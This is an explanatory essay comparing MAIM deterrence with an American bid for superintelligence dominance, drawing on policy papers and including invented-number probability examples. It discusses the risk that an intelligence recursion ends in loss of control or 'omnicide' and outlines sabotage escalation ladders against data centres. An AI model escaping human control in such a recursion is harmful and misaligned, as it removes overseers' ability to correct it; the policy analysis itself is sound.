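# Mutual assured AI malfunction versus an American bid for AI dominance

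## The two strategies and the terms of the dispute

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence in which great powers threaten to disable any artificial intelligence project that seeks sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its main competitor in American debate is the view that the United States should build a decisive and lasting lead in AI. In the strongest version, it would do this through a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Both are strategies for the years before superintelligence exists. Supporters of both believe that whoever builds it first may gain enormous power over everyone else, but they favour opposite policies in response.

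*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced MAIM in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI. A few months earlier, a congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire advanced AI. Nolan's Fortune article, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), presented the paper as a warning against that kind of plan.

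"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term MAIM for both a claim and a policy. The claim is that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that any state seeking sole control of superintelligence must already expect interference, a situation the paper calls the default. The policy is to preserve that situation deliberately, through clear signals and inspections, until states can agree on a more durable arrangement. Its three authors deny that they are recommending attacks on anyone's facilities, and compare themselves to the analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. An advocate of American dominance could accept the claim but reject the policy, agreeing that rivals will try sabotage and concluding that the United States should guard its projects better.

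### The strategies that MAIM's authors reject

Hendrycks and his co-authors sort the existing proposals into three strategies. Supporters of one, the hands-off strategy, want no restrictions on AI developers, AI chips or the release of model weights (the trained parameters that make up an AI model). They oppose mandatory testing and export controls because they assume AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this assumption is wrong for biological weapons and for attacks on power and water systems, where defenders have to patch every gap because an attacker needs only one.

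The moratorium strategy is a voluntary halt to AI development, either now or once tests show that a model has a hazardous ability, such as hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that militaries want these abilities, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and keep developing AI.

Under the monopoly strategy, one project would gain exclusive control of advanced AI. A milder version would give the work to an international consortium modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, but *Superintelligence Strategy* finds little interest in it among policymakers. The paper raises concerns about the national version, a government-led project to build superintelligence before China does, which it expects China to resist.

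Their own proposal, the Multipolar Strategy, combines deterrence through MAIM with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. Competitiveness means using AI to build up a country's own economy and armed forces.

This classification is useful but coarse. A government that seeks a commanding lead by helping private companies and denying chips to China fits neither the hands-off nor the monopoly category. The hands-off camp opposes export controls, and the government runs no single project of the kind the authors describe under monopoly. Classifying it requires asking how large a lead it wants and what that lead would let it do, and those questions require some vocabulary.

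### Superintelligence and the advantages it might bring

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary slightly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that performs most tasks at the level of the most competent humans, and suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

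MAIM's proponents find the term AGI unhelpful because AI abilities develop unevenly: models in 2024 could solve hard physics problems and still miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". They argue that a system might therefore become a national security problem long before it can do everything a person can, and that there will be no clear day on which AGI arrives. They prefer to watch for specific abilities: advanced cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. Experts whose discussion appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) reached a similar view. They preferred to judge strategic risk by what systems can do (automate research, act alone over long periods, affect military outcomes) rather than by benchmark scores. The choice matters for deterrence because a threat needs a trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence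 Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, concede that if a state threatened sabotage at the arrival of "AGI", its rivals would not know what would set it off.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose as the trigger an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Today's AI-assisted research does not count, because people still direct it. If a developer had one AI that could do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and ran 10,000 copies of it, the copies would on paper do the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that progress would speed up in proportion, but even a tenfold gain would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A state that was a few months behind could then be unable to catch up. People would also have little time to check each generation of systems before it built the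 next, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion at full speed would likely end in loss of control.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two grades of military advantage that a state could gain from such a lead. Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked. The paper's examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure but leave it able to launch its missiles. A strategic monopoly is one state's power, gained through AI, to overcome every rival, including by negating their nuclear deterrents. One example is the "transparent ocean", a way to find the nuclear submarines a country relies on to strike back. A monopoly bid is a state's attempt to reach superintelligence first in order to gain a strategic monopoly.

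Nobody knows whether a strategic monopoly is attainable. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat the methods for achieving one and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts they cite expect espionage to erode any advantage quickly. MAIM's proponents acknowledge a delay between invention and use. A superintelligence might design a complete missile defence, but the speed of building it could still depend on a country's existing factories. Rendall and colleagues add that mistaken fears can be dangerous too, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent may be quick to strike in a crisis.

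### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the risks of advanced AI. Its paper *Refining MAIM* defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. One side draws a red line and credibly threatens to respond if the other crosses it.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the best-known case. It is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, gives the standard account: if the United States launched a nuclear attack on China, China would very probably be able to retaliate with devastating effect, and the reverse holds as well, so neither attacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, puts the reasoning in a formula. Let π be the probability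 that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, V the value of the resulting victory, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. Waiting preserves the status quo, which the model values at about zero. Striking is worth as much as waiting when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, that is, when V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If we ignore I and assume that a strike has a one in ten chance of success, the value of victory would have to be nine times the harm from retaliation. That required value grows without limit as π approaches zero, which is why a secure ability to strike back keeps the peace in the model.

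The same paper treats a race to AGI as a contest without a second strike. If the winner controls its AGI, the loser has no means left to retaliate, and if the winner loses control, both are ruined. Waiting is therefore no longer safe, and a threat to respond afterwards is empty. This result depends on the assumption that AGI brings total domination, which Fearon doubts for superintelligence. If the assumption holds, a deterrent would have to work earlier than it does under MAD, where a state punishes an attack after it happens. Under MAIM, a state disables a project before anyone can finish it.

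Hendrycks and Khoja openly accept most of the resulting differences between MAIM and MAD. Nuclear retaliation requires knowing who attacked, but the threat of sabotage can work even if the saboteur is never identified, since a state may hesitate to start a project that somebody will wreck. They also set MAIM a smaller task. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, while MAIM only has to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can build a deterrence regime that they can verify. MAIM and MAD both rely on vulnerability. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. By analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres. MAIM would operate alongside MAD, since nuclear weapons would remain.

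The authors arrange the possible interference as an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, physical strikes on the same facilities, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Spelling out the rungs in advance is meant to stop one side from mistaking limited sabotage for the start of a war, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope the lower rungs can also serve as warnings.

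### Prevention and preemption

Preventive action uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Preemptive action responds to an attack that a state believes is imminent. Bertrand Russell's proposal to stop the rise of the Soviet Union with nuclear strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, was preventive because he was alarmed by future Soviet power.

MAIM's proponents do not consistently distinguish prevention from preemption. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to "preventive sabotage", while TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* refers to "preemptive sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "AI preemption" and liken it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, but by the usual distinction those efforts are preventive, since they are aimed at a weapon that Iran might later have. The choice of word affects the argument.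 Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as self-defence and suggest that a state could treat the pursuit of AI dominance as an act of war. Both claims are easiest to accept when the danger is close. Disabling a recursion that is weeks from producing a superintelligence would come near to preemption, but most of the sabotage that MAIM contemplates is closer to disabling a half-built data centre, which is prevention.

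### How large a lead

The competing positions fit on one scale, according to the advantage that a state seeks over its rivals.

| Position | What the state seeks | What its rivals keep |
|---|---|---|
| Shared restraint | A mutual halt or limit on the way to superintelligence | The same standing as everyone else |
| Modest lead | Stronger AI industry and armed forces, with its projects still open to sabotage | Their nuclear deterrents and the means to disable a monopoly bid |
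| Decisive lead | An advantage that rivals cannot close, perhaps as far as subnuclear dominance | Their nuclear deterrents, and not much else to bargain with |
| Monopoly | Superintelligence first, and with it the power to overcome every rival | Whatever the winner allows |

A dominance strategy is any policy in the lower two rows, and a monopoly bid is its strongest form. A government can pursue either through a national AGI project, which is a programme it leads or funds to build AGI or superintelligence.

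*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), at the top of the table, argues that states could agree to a mutual moratorium out of self-interest, because the more a government fears losing control of a superintelligence, the less it gains by cheating. The paper concedes that such an agreement could still fail for lack of verification methods, which is also the objection MAIM's proponents raise. Their scale of government control puts both a pause and an AI Manhattan Project at the high end, though the two would be at opposite ends of a scale of advantage.

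Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to be competitive in AI. They want it to make advanced chips at home, because it now depends on Taiwan for them and a Chinese invasion could give China the lead. They also want easier immigration for AI scientists, a secure supply of drones, and AI in military command, with people still approving the gravest decisions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promoted these proposals as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership". Hendrycks and colleagues therefore share the goal of American strength with advocates of dominance, but oppose seeking a monopoly. That distinction is hard to enforce, because the chips and data centres that make a country competitive are also the ones it would need to seek a monopoly.

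Advocates of dominance argue that superintelligence may give its first owner lasting power over all others, and that the United States should therefore make sure it is that owner. Defenders of MAIM answer that rivals who believe the same thing will sabotage the attempt, or fight over it, before the United States can finish. The dispute is over whether rivals could and would stop an American bid in time, and whether the United States would be safe if they failed.

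## The case for seeking a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for American dominance in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that he released in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him as a researcher. It has five steps:

1. Superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to whoever has it first.
2. China can compete for it.
3. A Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one.
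4. No enforceable agreement is available while the two countries are level.
5. The United States should therefore secure a large lead.

The conclusion depends on all four steps before it. If superintelligence brought only a modest advantage, or China could not build it, or the two governments could reach a deal and police it, the United States would have much less reason to run the risks of a race.

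Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, reach the same conclusion and then ask what a government-backed project would need to succeed. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, constitutional lawyers and data centre executives. They also toured a working AI data centre with former special forces operators to look for weaknesses. Many of their sources are anonymous and they blacked out long passages, so readers cannot check much of what they report. Their evidence mostly concerns security, and they largely assume that superintelligence would have the military value Aschenbrenner tries to show it would have.

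### A century of weapons in a decade

Aschenbrenner's military argument starts from the speed of research. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones. A country that used them to develop weapons might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and ample time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times the defender's manpower to dislodge an entrenched army. But the coalition's technology was, he estimates, 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000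 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The advantage came from fairly ordinary improvements: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. Aschenbrenner infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison proves little about a country that has them. Aschenbrenner separately argues that the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival used it. Better sensors would locate the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the rival's nuclear forces from inside its borders, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow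 these developments.

### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think AI probably could not cancel a nuclear deterrent. They discussed the question in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and, in detail, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in March 2026. They see three ways to cancel a deterrent: destroy the whole arsenal in one strike, disable the networks through which leaders would order retaliation, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives.

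Submarines are very hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes. But an attacker would have to find every submarine and every mobile launcher at the same moment, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks and play submarine recordings underwater. These measures are cheap and mostly low-tech, so a country that has fallen behind in AI can still use them.

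Missile defence also favours the attacker. The defender has less than 30 minutes to track and destroy what may be hundreds of missiles, moving at 20 times the speed of sound among decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites an American system under discussion that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even if a system could stop every missile, an attacker could use a nuclear torpedo or smuggle a bomb into the country.

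Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. AI-assisted intruders might disable early-warning systems or disrupt launch orders, which could at least delay a response. But rehearsing on the real networks would look like the start of an attack, and some retaliation does not depend on those networks. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may order retaliation if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

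Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that AI may help the side that hides, because it could improve military deception enough to become a "fog of war machine", a phrase that Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports. Geist also suspects that no computer could solve some of the search problems, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

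Aschenbrenner's best answer is speed, since countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani largely accept this. They told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt, and Lalwani granted that a leap from subhuman to superhuman AI within weeks or months "could really change the calculus". They also think a rival might miss some breakthroughs. China would notice an ocean full of new sensors, but it might not notice if AI suddenly got much better at analysing the satellite and signals data that the United States already collects. Aschenbrenner's own list includes both kinds of advance, since interceptors and drones in such numbers need factories, which would give rivals some warning, but better analysis of existing data does not.

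An advocate of dominance could also deny that a first strike has to be perfect. Most academic theorists believe that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would make any victory meaningless. But American policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could give the United States leverage well before it could find every submarine, by making American threats to escalate more believable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also warns that a large AI lead could upset mutual assured destruction. He notes that planners have long considered a first strike against an enemy's nuclear forces, which could begin and end a war within hours.

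These doubts are strong if AI progresses gradually, but much weaker if it advances suddenly. If progress is gradual, nuclear deterrents would probably survive a lead of a year or two, and the leader would have far less power than Aschenbrenner expects. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot dictate to Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. Losing the race would also be less dangerous, since American deterrents should survive a Chinese lead if Chinese deterrents would survive an American one. That makes it harder to claim that America's survival depends on winning.

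### Invention and diffusion

The military argument also assumes that the country that invents a technology gets most of the power from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, even when others led in the newest industries. In his account, the United States gained more in the late nineteenth century from training many engineers to use new machinery than Germany did from its lead in chemicals.

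Winter-Levy makes a similar point about armed forces. Even if a breakthrough arrived overnight, the military would have to test it, rewrite its doctrine and persuade its own bureaucracy, and it would move slowly where a mistake could mean nuclear war. He adds that the United States had unquestioned technological dominance over its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The Gulf War fits this view at least as well as it fits Aschenbrenner's, since the coalition won with weapons it had already built in quantity and trained people to use.

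Aschenbrenner expects AI to drive its own spread through the economy. Once it solves robotics, he argues in *Situational Awareness*, automated factories could expand fast enough to push economic growth into the tens of percent a year, and the leader would outproduce its rivals as well as outthink them. He also thinks the first superintelligences might be decisive before anyone deploys them widely, for example by disabling an enemy's forces through hacking. Ding's historical cases involve machines that people had to learn to use, so they may be a poor guide to a technology that could run itself. But AI would still depend on existing factories, as MAIM's proponents point out, and on electricity and a government's permission.

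### China as a rival and as a winner

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese AI models were at best level with those of second-tier American companies. He still saw a clear path for China to catch up by building bigger data centres than the United States and stealing American algorithms. China could already make chips with 7-nanometre features, the generation that Nvidia used for its A100, and he estimated that Huawei's version delivered a half to a third as much computing per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip. He thought China could afford the difference, because he expected electricity to be the tighter limit on the largest data centres. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American algorithms might be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in computing power, but only if American companies stopped China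 from stealing them.

In April 2025, Harris and Harris cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had matched OpenAI's best available model on many tests that January, and a Chinese plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They value the plan at $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices, about twice its value at market exchange rates. They also report that DeepSeek's chief executive named American export controls on chips as the main limit on Chinese progress. His view fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's confidence that China could get around its chip problem by spending more. On this evidence, China looks like a serious competitor, but limited access to chips may hold it back more than Aschenbrenner allows.

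Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory mainly because it might be permanent. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings because they relied on soldiers and police who could refuse orders. A dictator with superintelligence could replace those people with obedient robots and use AI to check every citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what China's leaders intend. He is also unsure which values are right, so he favours democracies for their ability to correct their own mistakes.

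Harris and Harris apply the same reasoning to China's own elite. They expect a superintelligence under Communist Party control to become Xi Jinping's personal tool, and he would then have no use for even the Politburo, the party's top leadership.

The comparison favours the United States only if an American project would stay under democratic control, which neither work assumes. Aschenbrenner thinks that if private companies built superintelligence alone, a chief executive might be able to overthrow the American government. Harris and Harris write that existing checks and balances were not designed for such a concentration of power, and that an American project would have to include new ones from the start. The United States has a better chance than China of keeping superintelligence under legal control, but this does not mean that an American victory would be safe.

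### Why advocates distrust a treaty

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a country a few months behind might never catch up. Each would then have a strong reason to cheat, on top of the mutual suspicion that *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, expects to defeat a moratorium.

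He draws the lesson from nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers agreed to deep cuts but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could have gained much by cheating. A world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, because any country that secretly built a few would suddenly be far stronger than everyone else. He thinks a limit on AI would be unstable in the same way, since even a short head start could decide the outcome. This reasoning depends on the military premise, because if deterrents survived a lead of several months, a country would gain less by cheating and a treaty would be easier to keep.

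Harris and Harris rely more on the records of Russia and China, whose governments they distrust. Russia violated its treaty with the United States on intermediate-range missiles, and several of their sources say China will not even discuss its nuclear build-up. No national security professional they spoke to took cooperation seriously. They would consider an agreement that needed no trust, enforced by tamper-proof monitors and remote shut-off switches on AI chips, but they think the technology is years away.

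*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Aschenbrenner is too pessimistic about international cooperation and does not properly consider a pause. It says this is because he treats AI almost entirely as a matter of national security, and that great powers thinking in those terms have often failed to deal with threats to all of humanity. The objection has some force, because a government that has decided a treaty is impossible will not pay for the monitoring that might make one possible. Harris and Harris partly avoid this problem, since they want an American project to support work on enforcement technology.

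### Three forms of national effort

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of about two years, partly because he thinks it would leave time for safety work. He expects everyone would rush if the lead were only two months.

In a private race with state support, companies compete as they do now while the government supplies land, power or money and keeps chips from rivals. This option costs taxpayers the least and is the least disruptive. Aschenbrenner, like Harris and Harris, thinks it fails on security because American companies cannot keep Chinese spies out by themselves.

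Harris and Harris prefer a public-private programme. Most of the energy and defence specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run AI research day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose that the Department of Energy supervise the project, including its security, chain of command and control of the AI systems, while the companies do the technical work. The project would still need private money. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of the federal government's discretionary budget, so they suggest letting investors profit from any models that the project can safely sell. Taxpayers would fund security and oversight, which investors have little reason to pay for.

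A nationalised project would put the researchers and their work directly under the government, as the Manhattan Project did. Some AI company employees privately urged Gladstone to recommend this. Aschenbrenner thinks this could happen, but in *IV. The Project*, a later chapter of his manuscript, he expects a looser arrangement, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, arguing that officials will take charge once they grasp what the companies are building, whether or not anyone recommends it. He expects the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

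Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that such dates were far too early. He cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 percent and the best AI system at the time scored 43 percent. That example is now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026), in "Claude Opus 5", verified a score of 97.5 percent for Anthropic's model on the first version of the test. Kannegieter's warning about policy has held up better. He argued that leaders who believe a few years will settle everything can justify almost any measure, including some that would be hard to undo if the date turned out to be wrong.

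### How large a project could become

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power a national project could gather. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that the government starts the project, pools the private sector's AI chips and spends as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share was 0.8 percent, which would be about $244 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project peaked at half that share.

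They measure training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs. Berg and Ho assume three years of spending with 80 percent going to hardware, a 30 percent yearly improvement in what a dollar buys, and a run of 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) that uses 40 percent of the chips' capacity. A less precise number format then doubles the speed:

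0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A second method, which extends the trend in Nvidia's sales, gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settle on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* had projected runs of that size for 2030 without a national project, with electricity as the first likely obstacle.

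The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. Berg and Ho think the government could supply this power, since companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and emergency powers could give the project priority. They admit that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that such a large order would raise prices, and that engineers need time for smaller trial runs before they attempt a huge one.

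Epoch AI (September 2026), in "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026", ranks xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, so the imagined project would need nearly eight times as much power. Money looks like less of an obstacle than in 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026), in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...", puts the four companies' planned investment at about three times the Apollo-scale budget, though not all of it goes to AI or stays in the United States. A government could also pool the country's chips, which Berg and Ho calculate would by itself make the largest project four or five times bigger and bring progress forward by about a year.

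They estimate that, with the extra spending, the total gain would be about two years, the same length as the lead Aschenbrenner wants. But they measure that gain against the expected course of American AI, and it would become a two-year lead over China only if China did not respond with its own project.

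## The argument that a bid for monopoly invites sabotage

MAIM's proponents expect China to do more than build a rival project. They think it would attack the American one before it was finished, and this is their main objection to a national AGI project. Hendrycks and colleagues spread the reasoning over several parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Whether the builder keeps or loses control of superintelligence, its rivals' survival is in danger.
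2. Rivals can see the project in time to act.
3. They can disable it at a cost they can bear.
4. They would rather act than acquiesce.
5. The builder can foresee all of this.

According to this argument, a bid for monopoly would either provoke rivals into disabling the project before it produced anything decisive, or start a struggle that grew into a wider conflict. A government that foresaw this would not make the bid.

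The argument opens with the premise that China would be at the mercy of the United States if the United States kept control of a superintelligence, and in as much danger as everyone else if the United States lost control of it. China can therefore judge the project a threat without knowing how competent American engineers are. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, and that even allies would worry about a loss of control.

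A commenter on Wildeford's article, who writes as a co-author of the MAIM paper, argues that if the United States keeps control of its AI, the danger to China depends on the gap between the two countries' systems, however good the American ones are in absolute terms. If both governments were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to attack. But an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap. By the same reasoning, the commenter says, stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap.

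Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubts, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that such a gap would open. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. Advocates of dominance cannot easily use this objection, because their own case assumes a decisive military advantage. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if they are right about the advantage, China would be rational to see an American project as a threat to its existence. The two governments could still hold different beliefs. China might dismiss superintelligence until the United States had built it, or it might attack a project that was never going to succeed.

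Hendrycks and colleagues' premises about detection and sabotage depend partly on the kind of project they have in mind. They describe a compound in the American desert, supplied with chips under the Defense Production Act and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. It would be visible to satellites and within reach of missiles. Harris and Harris prefer a supervised partnership with private companies. The argument applies less directly to that arrangement, because its data centres might look much like those in the rest of the AI industry.

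### The outcome tree for an American project

*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a tree diagram of what might follow if the United States began a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. At the first fork, China either sabotages the project, which leads to escalation, or leaves it alone. In the second case, one of the two countries outpaces the other, and the outcome depends on whether that country can control its intelligence recursion.

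If the leader loses control, everyone dies ("omnicide"). If either China or the United States gets ahead, keeps control and creates a superweapon, it crushes the other. The United States could also get ahead and keep control without the recursion producing superintelligence or a superweapon. In that case the balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing still condemns the bid for monopoly as a severe escalation.

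Only one of these endings gives the project's supporters what they wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome, but they attach no probabilities to the branches, so "typical" is their judgement and does not follow from the diagram. They also use "escalation" for everything from an angry protest by Beijing to a war. They leave out the cases in which a Chinese attack fails or leads to negotiations.

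A fair comparison would need a second tree that starts with an American decision not to build. That tree could include some of the same disasters, such as a Chinese superweapon and an uncontrolled recursion in China. An advocate of dominance could accept every branch of the existing tree and still think that not building was worse.

### An example with invented numbers

Because the tree has no probabilities, it cannot show which premises matter most. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything. Suppose China detects the project in time with probability 0.9 and, having detected it, is willing to act with probability 0.6. It then makes five independent attempts at sabotage, each with a 0.3 chance of ending the project. All five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.83. The project therefore survives with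 probability

1 − (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.83) ≈ 0.55.

Suppose also that a surviving project always reaches superintelligence, and that the United States then has a 20 percent chance of losing control of it. The chance that the United States controls a superintelligence is then 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. The remaining 0.56 consists of a 0.45 chance that sabotage ends the project and a 0.11 chance that the project survives but the United States loses control.

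The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Change | Project survives | Project survives and stays under control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Detection is certain | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Detection falls to 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Willingness is certain | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Willingness falls to 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Each attempt has a 0.6 chance | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Each attempt has a 0.15 chance | 0.70 | 0.56 |
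| China makes only one attempt | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Chance of losing control is 50 percent | 0.55 | 0.28 |

Halving the chance of detection helps the builder exactly as much as halving China's willingness to act, but willingness has more room to rise. Detection starts at 0.9, and five attempts already make eventual success likely, so better spying or hacking would not add much. If China were certain to act, the project's chance of survival would fall by more than half. With the other numbers fixed, China has to be about two-thirds likely to act before the project is more likely to fail than to survive. In this example, the argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that China would rather attack than acquiesce. For someone who was sure China would act but gave it only a 0.3 chance of noticing the project, the argument would depend mostly on detection.

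The detection figure also covers only one of two possible mistakes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that a government can miss a real bid or mistake normal activity for one. Suppose China watches ten ordinary AI projects and has a 5 percent chance of misreading each. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. A government could miss fewer real bids by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then attack more projects that posed no threat.

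Escalation is more likely than successful sabotage. China attacks with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and all five of its attempts fail in about a sixth of those cases. The tree therefore omits an outcome with a probability of about 0.09, in which the United States has been attacked and still has its project. Better defences would make such failures more common, but they would prevent escalation only if they also deterred China from attacking.

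The 20 percent risk of losing control would be alarming even if China did nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would accept a double-digit risk if they thought the alternative was losing to a rival. They contrast this with the first atomic test, when some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. In the example, sabotage lowers the overall chance of losing control from 20 percent to 11 percent, so even a country with no stake in the rivalry might prefer that China's sabotage succeed.

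### Why the attempts may not be independent

The figure of 0.83 is probably too high, because separate attempts can fail for the same reason. Suppose the project is equally likely to be well protected, so that each attempt has a 0.05 chance of working, or badly protected, so that each has a 0.55 chance. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one of five attempts works drops to about 0.60, and the project's chance of survival rises to 0.67. In the extreme case, where either every attempt would work or none would, five attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, and the project's chance of survival is 0.84.

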